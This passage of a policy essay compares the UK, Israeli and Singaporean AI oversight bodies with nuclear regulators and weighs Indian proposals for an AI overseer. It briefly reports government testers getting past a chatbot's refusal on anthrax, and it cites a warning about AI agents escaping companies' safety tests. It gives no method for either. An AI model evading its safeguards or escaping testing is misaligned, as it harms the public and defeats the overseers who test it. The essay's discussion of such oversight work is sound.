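Britain's AI body began in 2023 as a task force whose chairman, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the technology minister. It became the AI Safety Institute that November. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments could test AI for national security risks, because the tests needed very sensitive knowledge. The institute is now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, an ordinary ministry. It kept its staff and purpose when Sunak lost office in 2024.

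Britain's AI Security Institute, as it has been called since February 2025, gives its budget as 66 million pounds a year. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than 1.5 billion pounds. It says its "unique structure within the government" lets it run like a start-up. It has more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its job advertisements have offered roughly 65,000 to 145,000 pounds, including a special allowance on top of the civil service salary. AI companies can pay far more, so the institute also depends on people who want to do this kind of work.

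The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the British institute trying to make a chatbot give them instructions for producing anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used a custom algorithm. The institute gets some models before release for such tests, but only by agreement with the developers. Mohanty and Bharadwaj point out in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) that it has no regulatory powers, whereas the European Union's AI Office can enforce the EU's AI Act. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 before the institute had received it, the institute could only ask for early access to later models.

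The UK's AI Security Institute publishes its testing software, its research and some results for named models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models. In it, the institute said its researchers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried. But the report did not name the models, so a customer could not tell which had the weakest safeguards. Publishing some details would help attackers, and companies might stop sharing models if the institute embarrassed them. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each reason matters, because the institute needs the companies' goodwill.

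The institute has been open about the limits of its methods. In July it warned that cheap tests can underestimate how dangerous a model is, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The warning helps justify the institute's budget, but it is technically sound, because a model that fails at a hacking task in a short attempt may succeed in a longer one.

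Politicians can easily redirect the institute because it is part of a ministry. DIGIT reported that when the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name, it added a team on criminal misuse and dropped research on bias and freedom of speech. The ministry also promotes AI. A junior minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute worked with security experts to ensure that AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Star nevertheless reports that the institute is becoming a model for other countries.

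### Israel's directorate under the Prime Minister

Israel's National AI Directorate, which the government approved on 25 September 2025, is the closest foreign counterpart to the Indian arrangement because it is a unit of the Prime Minister's Office. CTech's *Netanyahu's office takes direct control of Israel's AI policy* reports that the office appointed Erez Askal, a retired brigadier general who had led a military intelligence unit, without an open competition. Port2Port's *National AI Hub Launched by Israeli Government* reports that the directorate's budget for 2025–26 was 120 million shekels, which is less than half of what the British institute receives in a single year.

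According to a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post, Israel's AI directorate is meant to make the country "a global AI superpower" and to serve as the central arm for promoting innovation, regulation, infrastructure and research. Its duties to promote and regulate AI therefore conflict from the start. As far as is publicly known, it cannot make a company hand over a model or stop a release. The Jerusalem Post's *New AI directorate may test Israel's cyber hierarchy* predicts that the directorate's responsibilities will overlap with those of the country's cyber authorities.

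The directorate was not especially quick, despite its direct access to the Prime Minister. The government was supposed to approve a multi-year national plan within 120 days, or by late January 2026. It approved a preliminary work plan in May, according to JNS's *Israel launches AI strategy centered on talent, computing power and fast-track incubators*. In June it adopted a broader set of policies covering infrastructure, research, jobs and international cooperation, as Israel National News reported.

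Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* describes the plan as the fourth national plan proposed since 2019, and criticizes it for leaving out a supercomputer and an Israeli language model and for not addressing the electricity shortage. It also notes that the Prime Minister's Office was promoting the directorate as elections approached. These criticisms concern industrial policy. As far as is publicly known, the directorate has not published any test of a model's dangers, and its critics don't seem to have expected one.

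A year is little time to judge it. Earlier Israeli efforts without such a directorate also struggled. The State Comptroller, Israel's public auditor, traced them back to 2018, when the National Security Council's chief of staff appointed people to draft a plan on the Prime Minister's instructions.

### Singapore's university centre

In 2024 Singapore put its AI safety institute in the Digital Trust Centre, an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University. India's network of partner institutions also relies on universities, but Singapore chose a single host. The centre has no power over companies.

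Singapore has found work that larger countries had neglected. In 2025 it led a group of government testers who checked how well two models' safeguards worked in ten languages, including Telugu, Malay and Swahili. Developers had made both models available for download, so the testers needed no confidential access. They often found the safeguards somewhat weaker outside English. Native speakers had to check the results, partly because automated grading proved unreliable in some languages.

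### The five features compared

The table sets these bodies beside India's Department of Atomic Energy (DAE), using the five features of insulation.

| Body | Reporting line | Money | Staff | Secrecy | Self-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's DAE | Prime Minister | The AEC exercises the government's financial powers | Own recruitment and promotion rules | Own law | Its secretary leads the council that first hears appeals against the AERB |
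| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Up to five commissioners, whom the Senate confirms | Congress votes it; fees from industry repay most | Own experts, plus the promoter's laboratories | Publishes most safety findings | None; it runs no power reactors |
| Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority | Five commissioners, whom the Diet approves | Through the environment ministry | Own experts, with limits on moving to promoters | Streams regular meetings | None |
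| France's nuclear authority | Five commissioners, whom the President and Parliament's leaders choose | State budget | Own experts since 2025 | Publishes decisions | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Technology minister | £66 million a year | Pay allowances; hires from AI companies | Keeps companies' secrets by agreement | None; it tests other people's models |
| Israel's AI directorate | Prime Minister | 120 million shekels for 2025–26 | Head appointed without competition | No special law publicly known | Promotes AI and helps to shape its regulation |
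| Singapore's institute | University, with government backing | Public research funds | University researchers | No special law publicly known | None; it tests other people's models |

An agency can have freedom over staff and money without the other three features. The British institute could hire specialists quickly, pay them more than other civil servants and give them powerful computers while answering to an ordinary minister. A Prime Minister's backing while it recruited its first staff may have helped it get those freedoms, but it didn't need his successor to be as enthusiastic to keep them.

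A regulator can also have both technical skill and independence, as France's did at Flamanville and Japan's did at Tsuruga. Both had engineers who could dispute the operator's analysis, and commissioners whom the ministry promoting nuclear power couldn't simply overrule. Before 1974, American regulators had capable engineers, but their superiors also wanted a breeder reactor. Before 2011, Japanese regulators lacked both independence and enough expertise. Britain's AI institute has skilled people who don't work for the developers, but it can't require developers to show it a model or stop them from releasing one.

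In 1974 Congress could divide the commission's staff and order the promoting agency's laboratories to cooperate with the regulator, because the government owned or paid for almost all of them. AI institutes lack this advantage because most leading AI specialists work for private companies, many of them abroad. A government has to hire its testers away from the companies or train them itself.

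## Would a body like these help or hinder the oversight of frontier AI?

Several Indian writers want a new AI body, and some name ISRO or the nuclear programme as the model. The most detailed plan comes from Vasu Eda, founder of the Eda Institute, in ThePrint's *India's AI Mission is flying blind without technocrats*. He proposes an institution of 100 to 150 people in the Prime Minister's Office. Most senior staff would come from places such as frontier AI companies and research universities, in India and abroad, and serve fixed multi-year terms. They would judge whether the government's spending on chips and models was getting results, move the money if it wasn't, and try to attract Indian researchers home. MeitY and the IndiaAI Mission would continue alongside. He models the institution on Israel's AI directorate and DARPA, the American defence research agency, which has about 220 people.

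In *India's AI needs an Isro-like push* (2025), Sudhanshu Kumar, a doctoral student at Jawaharlal Nehru University, proposes an artificial intelligence research organisation, or AIRO. He wants it to strengthen AI development as ISRO did for space technology, but he gives the proposal only one sentence.

Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026), of the Strategic Foresight Group in Mumbai, propose a national mission on AI for scientific discovery, modelled on ISRO's success and supported by 10 to 12 centres of excellence. They also suggest oversight measures, including a unit in the National Security Council to watch for extreme threats and a compulsory national security impact report for every model, Indian or imported.

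All three plans are mainly about building AI. ISRO's cheap, reliable rockets are a good argument for giving engineers freedom to build, but they aren't evidence that ISRO could judge other people's rockets. An overseer has to find faults in products it didn't make, early enough to matter, and report them to people who would rather not hear about them. It needs access to the models, staff who can speak freely, and somebody with a duty to act on what they find, but it doesn't need a factory or a monopoly. The five features of insulation should therefore be judged differently when the aim is oversight.

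### The reporting line

A model that can find software flaws concerns the Reserve Bank, the power ministry, the police and the armed forces. MeitY can't give orders to any of them, but the Prime Minister can. Drawing on interviews for a forthcoming book, Eda adds that the PMO reviews projects and holds people to deadlines more consistently than the rest of the government. Foreign governments might also pay more attention to an office that speaks for the Prime Minister.

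In practice, Indian Prime Ministers have not had much time to oversee the agencies under them. Manmohan Singh was the minister for space when his department kept the Devas lease out of its note to the Cabinet. Gopalakrishnan saw no action from the PMO on his list of nuclear safety faults. A Prime Minister also has a stake in the success of AI. Narendra Modi, whose government hosted the AI Impact Summit, might not welcome a warning from his own office that an Indian model was unsafe.

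Eda could fairly answer that Singh's officials misled him, so the fault lay with the people who wrote the note. This reading also suggests a more modest arrangement, in which the head of an AI body could take an urgent warning straight to the Prime Minister, while an ordinary minister answered for the body in Parliament.

CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team, shows what an agency under MeitY can do without reporting directly to the prime minister. Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reports that in July 2026 MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, said India was talking to American officials about joining Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in critical software with its Mythos model. Krishnan thought existing models could do 60 to 70 per cent of the testing in the meantime. IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for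 Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reports that CERT-In set up a "war room" for this testing, and that American export restrictions were the main obstacle to getting Mythos.

By November, CERT-In was using Mythos on limited data in an isolated environment, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. The PMO may have helped behind the scenes, so CERT-In's access doesn't prove that a direct line is useless. CERT-In obtained the model to search Indian software for flaws, which is a different job from examining the model's own dangers.

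### Freedom to spend

Testers can't plan their computing a year ahead because they don't know when a company will release its next model. They would lose weeks if they had to ask the finance ministry each time. Eda's evidence against the present system is that the IndiaAI Mission spent only 32 per cent of its funds in 2025–26, according to a parliamentary committee, and had its budget halved for the next year.

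But the DAE, with all of the AEC's financial powers, spent almost exactly the same share of its early budgets for the Kalpakkam power station. Freedom from the finance ministry does little to help an agency that is waiting for suppliers or hasn't decided what to buy. The power to approve one's own projects also has a drawback, as the Department of Space's low estimate for the GSAT-6A satellite showed.

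A testing office would have less opportunity for this kind of thing, because it would have no satellites or reactors to build. It would mostly pay for salaries, computing and a few contracts. It could probably manage with an annual grant that it could move freely between these items and that the CAG would audit afterwards.

Eda wants much more than that, since his institution could also redirect the IndiaAI Mission's money. Developers who depend on subsidised chips would listen to it, but the institution would then both choose the projects and judge the results. The AEC's Member for Finance was meant to check a similar arrangement, though the member has often been a busy official doing the job part-time.

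### Freedom to hire

The feature with the best case for copying is these agencies' freedom to choose their own staff. Generalists who change posts every few years can do hardly any of the work of overseeing AI. The DAE's training school, ISRO's promotions on merit and C-DOT's young engineers all suggest that Indian agencies do better technical work when they have this freedom. Eda thinks researchers abroad care less about pay than about whether they would respect their colleagues. He recalls that South Korea's President Park Chung-hee wrote personally to Korean scientists overseas in the 1960s to ask them to return. But Korea also paid returning scientists much more than its professors earned, so the letters may not have been what persuaded them.

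The drawback of the Indian model is that special staff rules tend to produce a closed community, like the one that supplied most of the AERB's reviewers. Eda's fixed terms would avoid lifelong careers inside one department, but a tester who came from an AI company and expected to return to one would have a reason to be lenient with it.

The usual remedy for conflicts of interest is to bar people from judging a former employer's products and to make them wait before joining a company they have tested. Waiting periods make recruitment harder, because an engineer who would serve three years in Delhi may not do so if it means another two years shut out of the industry. A government could pay people during the waiting period, which would be expensive but would cost far less than a reactor.

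### Secrecy

An AI body without legal protection for the information it holds would learn very little from companies or foreign governments. Publishing a software flaw before engineers had fixed it would also be dangerous.

India's nuclear record, especially the government's refusal to release the 1995 list of safety faults, shows the risk of broad secrecy laws. If India copied section 39 of the SHANTI Act for AI, an office that decides for itself what to restrict could withhold the impact reports that Waslekar and colleagues want for every model.

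India doesn't need such a law, because its existing laws are adequate. The RTI Act exempts security and commercial secrets, as well as anything a foreign government has supplied in confidence. In November 2023 the government added CERT-In, an agency under MeitY, to the list of security bodies that the Act mostly doesn't cover. CERT-In now has more protection from RTI requests than the DAE had before the SHANTI Act.

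The law sets no date for secrecy to end. By custom, someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and publishes it after a fixed period, often 90 days, which gives the maker time to repair it and a reason not to delay. An AI body could follow a similar rule for its findings, withholding the method where it had to but publishing at least the number of serious faults and how many the companies had fixed. If the DAE had followed such a rule, the public would have known by the late 1990s whether engineers had dealt with the list.

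### Judging its own work

Some people defend self-regulation on the grounds that outsiders are slow and often know less than the people they inspect. ISRO's own committee traced the 2021 GSLV failure to a leaking valve, and ISRO published the result. But BARC's managers reportedly went against a safety committee's advice after the 2003 accident at Kalpakkam, and ISRO has not published the causes of its last two PSLV failures. Whether a self-regulating agency is candid seems to depend a lot on who runs it and how serious the consequences of the failure would be.

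An AI overseer could make serious mistakes that need regulating, even though it wouldn't build anything. It could miss a dangerous ability, leak a company's secrets, or withhold a warning. An outside inspector could find such mistakes without repeating the overseer's tests, for example by comparing the date the office learned of a danger with the date it told anyone. The CAG's audit of the AERB worked in much this way, and its auditors didn't claim to understand reactors.

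### Is AI anything like a reactor or a rocket?

A government can find and count reactors. Inspectors can weigh and seal uranium and plutonium, and a rocket launch is visible from other countries. In India, the state has run nearly all reactors and rocket launches.

A finished AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Waslekar and colleagues give an example from Mumbai, though they don't mean it as a warning. Fractal AI took a model that others had already developed from the Chinese DeepSeek R1 and trained it further for about 499 dollars to make Fathom-R1-14B, which did better on competition mathematics than some models of its own size or larger. The model is harmless, but making it required no site, licence or imported material that an inspector could have noticed. AI agents also get into places where nobody put them. Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged*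 (2026) reports that in October 2026 CERT-In warned of AI attackers run by criminals and others that had strayed out of AI companies' own safety tests.

The parts of nuclear oversight that rely on physical security and accounting for material don't transfer well to frontier AI, and neither does a single national operator. The institutional lessons do, because they depend on who knows about a fault and who would be embarrassed by it. Users can see whether a model translates Tamil properly, much as anyone can see whether a satellite has reached orbit, but they can't see whether it would help an attacker shut down a power grid. In that respect, frontier AI is more like a reactor with faulty emergency cooling, which runs normally until that cooling is needed. Indian companies that buy a foreign model are in much the same position as the customers who had satellites on PSLV-C62, since the seller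 knows things about the product that they don't.

The journalist T. K. Arun thinks the nuclear comparison is closer than this. In April 2026 he noted that Anthropic had limited Mythos to 40 organisations, all American except Britain's AI Security Institute. He compared the American position to that of 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Anthropic is a private company, but so is Nvidia, and Washington decides which Chinese customers may buy Nvidia's best chips. Training a frontier model also takes an enormous number of chips, and governments can count chips, watch large data centres and stop exports, as they do with nuclear equipment. Waslekar and colleagues count 850,000 high-end chips in the United States in late 2025, 110,000 in China and 38,000 of various kinds in India's public programme.

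This is a good description of how companies train the best models, and the export directive of June 2026 supports it. But it helps mainly the governments that have the chips and the developers on their own territory. India has neither, so it would be subject to such controls, as it was after its nuclear test in 1974. The monopoly may also be short-lived. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States did, but Arun himself thought a Chinese company might match Mythos within weeks, and noted that DeepSeek had just released a model developed on Chinese chips.

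Arun concludes that the state must build its own frontier AI, as Nehru's governments built atomic energy and space programmes. An Indian Mythos would help Indian engineers find flaws before attackers did. It wouldn't deter attackers as a nuclear arsenal does, since a criminal gang has no cities to threaten and may be hard to identify. India would also still have to oversee the foreign models that its banks and hospitals use.

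Waslekar and colleagues would rather use India's market, which they put at 900 million customers, as leverage. They cite the government's 2023 decision to require licences for imported laptops, after which Apple, Dell and Lenovo stepped up their plans to assemble computers in India. But online models don't pass through customs as laptops do, and the government softened the rule within months after the industry and Washington objected. Brazil is their better example. Its data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data, with a daily fine for disobeying, and Meta changed its practices. The authority is an ordinary regulator with a specific power over a specific practice, and it did not need a commission or a secrecy law.

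### A weakness in the internet's cryptography

The joint statement on cryptography that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI made on 5 December is a good test of these designs. It disclosed weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems that banks and websites use to protect messages, which are supposed to take an attacker impossibly long to solve. A company can patch a bug in a program, but to fix these weaknesses it has to switch to a different cryptographic method. The weaknesses don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which were designed to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. The two companies told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret.

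Britain knew before the companies' announcement. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 3 December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and said it had heard of it from its American partner through classified channels. No public report shows that Washington or the companies briefed India. Indian officials may have been briefed in secret, but they have not said so.

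India has a lot at stake. According to Aiyar's *Fear is the key* (2026), its instant payment system, UPI, handles about 824 million payments a day on average, worth a little over a trillion rupees.

The table shows how the news would travel under three possible arrangements. The third is a technical office that hires its own specialists and has an outside inspector with security clearance.

| | A body like the DAE | MeitY as it is now | Technical office with an inspector |
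|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears first | Its head, if Washington trusts the body, and then the Prime Minister | MeitY or CERT-In, perhaps only from the public announcement | The office, if Washington trusts it |
| Who can judge the news | Its own staff | University cryptographers and a Reserve Bank committee, without the secret details | Its own staff and outside cryptographers with clearance |
| Who warns the banks | The Reserve Bank, once the body tells it | The Reserve Bank and CERT-In | The Reserve Bank, under an agreement made beforehand |
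| Who checks the warning | Nobody outside | Auditors and parliamentary committees, much later | The inspector |

A body like the DAE has its best chance in the first row, because Washington might prefer to confide in a small office with a strict secrecy law and a direct line to the Prime Minister. But Britain's centre is part of its signals intelligence agency, which has worked with the Americans since the Second World War. The centre probably heard the news because of that alliance, which India can't replicate by moving an office within its government.

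Once the DAE-like body had heard, it would have to decide whom to tell, and its habit of secrecy would affect that decision. Kampani argues that scientists in the nuclear weapons programme kept the bomb so secret that the air force joined too late to prepare its aircraft. Banks are in a similar position, since they have to replace the old cryptography themselves. If the body told the Reserve Bank only that there was a threat, the Reserve Bank could not explain to a sceptical bank why it should spend the money now. Nobody outside the body would ever find out whether it had waited a day or two months to pass on the warning.

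As far as is publicly known, MeitY has no special channel, but other Indian institutions had already started on the problem. *Could Tomorrow's Computers Break Today's Payment Security?*, in Open Magazine, reports that a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank called for coordinated preparations. The Reserve Bank then set up a committee on quantum-safe finance before the American warning. According to Free Press Journal's *AI Threat*, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras convenes the committee, and its members include MeitY, the science department, the State Bank of India and the company that runs UPI. CERT-In's *Advisories* list technical guidelines on keeping an inventory of the cryptography in an organisation's systems. A bank with such an inventory can start replacing the old methods without knowing which one is weak. The Reserve Bank has also alerted banks and other lenders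 to the risks, according to Aiyar's column.

The weak points are judgement and responsibility. Five days before the joint statement, Anthropic had published separate research about a theoretical quantum attack on the new standards. The Free Press Journal's editorial of 4 December seems to treat the two as one story. It also raises concerns about AES, a widely used cipher, although nobody had named it. A bank manager who read such reports could easily conclude that the new standards were broken too and put off moving to them, which would be the wrong response. Someone in the government with the right training needed to explain within hours that the research and the warning were separate, and that banks should keep moving to the new standards. It also wasn't settled whose job that was. In July an inter-ministerial group was still working out who is responsible for what in financial cybersecurity,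 according to Free Press Journal's *India Plans National Cybersecurity Strategy For Finance Sector With AI Risk Focus*.

A technical office could have done this even without a briefing. On 2 December the US National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the change, and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. From that announcement alone, competent cryptographers could have advised Indian banks to start with records that must stay secret for years. With a briefing, the office could have told the Reserve Bank which systems to change first without disclosing the method of attack. The inspector would later check when the office knew, whom it told, and whether its advice was right.

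Letting an inspector read the office's papers need not stop Washington from sharing secrets with it. The Americans confided in Britain's intelligence agencies even though those agencies answer to a parliamentary committee and to outside commissioners who can see secret material. A more serious difficulty is that the office might hear nothing and have little to do in most months. It would then have to keep good cryptographers interested, which is one more reason to let it do research as well as wait for news.

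### If the overseer also builds national models

In November 2026 officials said the government was likely to push departments in critical sectors, such as defence and aerospace, towards Indian models, and might ask some to avoid foreign frontier models completely. According to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026), the IndiaAI Mission has approved 20 models from 12 start-ups. One official said some had reached up to 80 per cent of the capacity of the leading frontier models.

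If one body both built those models and oversaw AI, the same staff would calculate the 80 per cent figure, advise the army to stop using a foreign rival, and certify that the replacement was safe. Each safety problem they found in a foreign model would help their own product. Even if they were honest, neither the army nor the foreign company could be sure of it. This is the same conflict between promoting and regulating, with an added commercial motive, and it resembles the one in the SHANTI Act's arrangements for appeals against the nuclear regulator.

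There is a reasonable argument for combining the jobs. People who have trained a model know where it is likely to go wrong. India may not have enough of them for two organisations, and a regulator that cannot build models may come to rely on the builders, as the AERB did. The answer may be to let an overseer train small models for research but give it no products to sell and no adoption targets. If two bodies had to share specialists, they could at least bar anyone from testing a model they helped to build or fund, and run the same tests on Indian and foreign models.

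Eda's institution would not build models itself, so it avoids the most direct form of the conflict. But he says its final measure of success is whether Indian companies start making serious bets on frontier AI. By that measure, a safety finding that delayed an Indian company's first large model would count against the people who made the finding. The institution would be more useful as a well-informed buyer. It could refuse public money to a developer that hadn't done its safety tests, while another office decided whether the tests were good enough.

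Waslekar and colleagues propose separating the science mission from the security unit, which is an advantage. But both would come under the Prime Minister, who would also chair a national AI council with members from ISRO, the defence research organisation and MeitY. A dispute between a builder and a critic would end up with the Prime Minister, as Gopalakrishnan's did. Waslekar and colleagues also suggest that Parliament debate AI policy before the ministries write it. This is a more promising departure from the nuclear tradition, in which MPs had about five minutes each.

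An overseer that builds nothing can still come under a foreign company's influence, because it needs the company's models. CERT-In has Mythos only as long as Anthropic and the American government agree. In the same autumn that it got the model, it warned the public about agents that had escaped from AI companies' tests, so its dependence hadn't kept it quiet about the industry. But a general warning harms a company much less than a published report on the faults of its newest product. An Indian tester who wanted to publish such a report would have to consider the risk of losing access to the next model.
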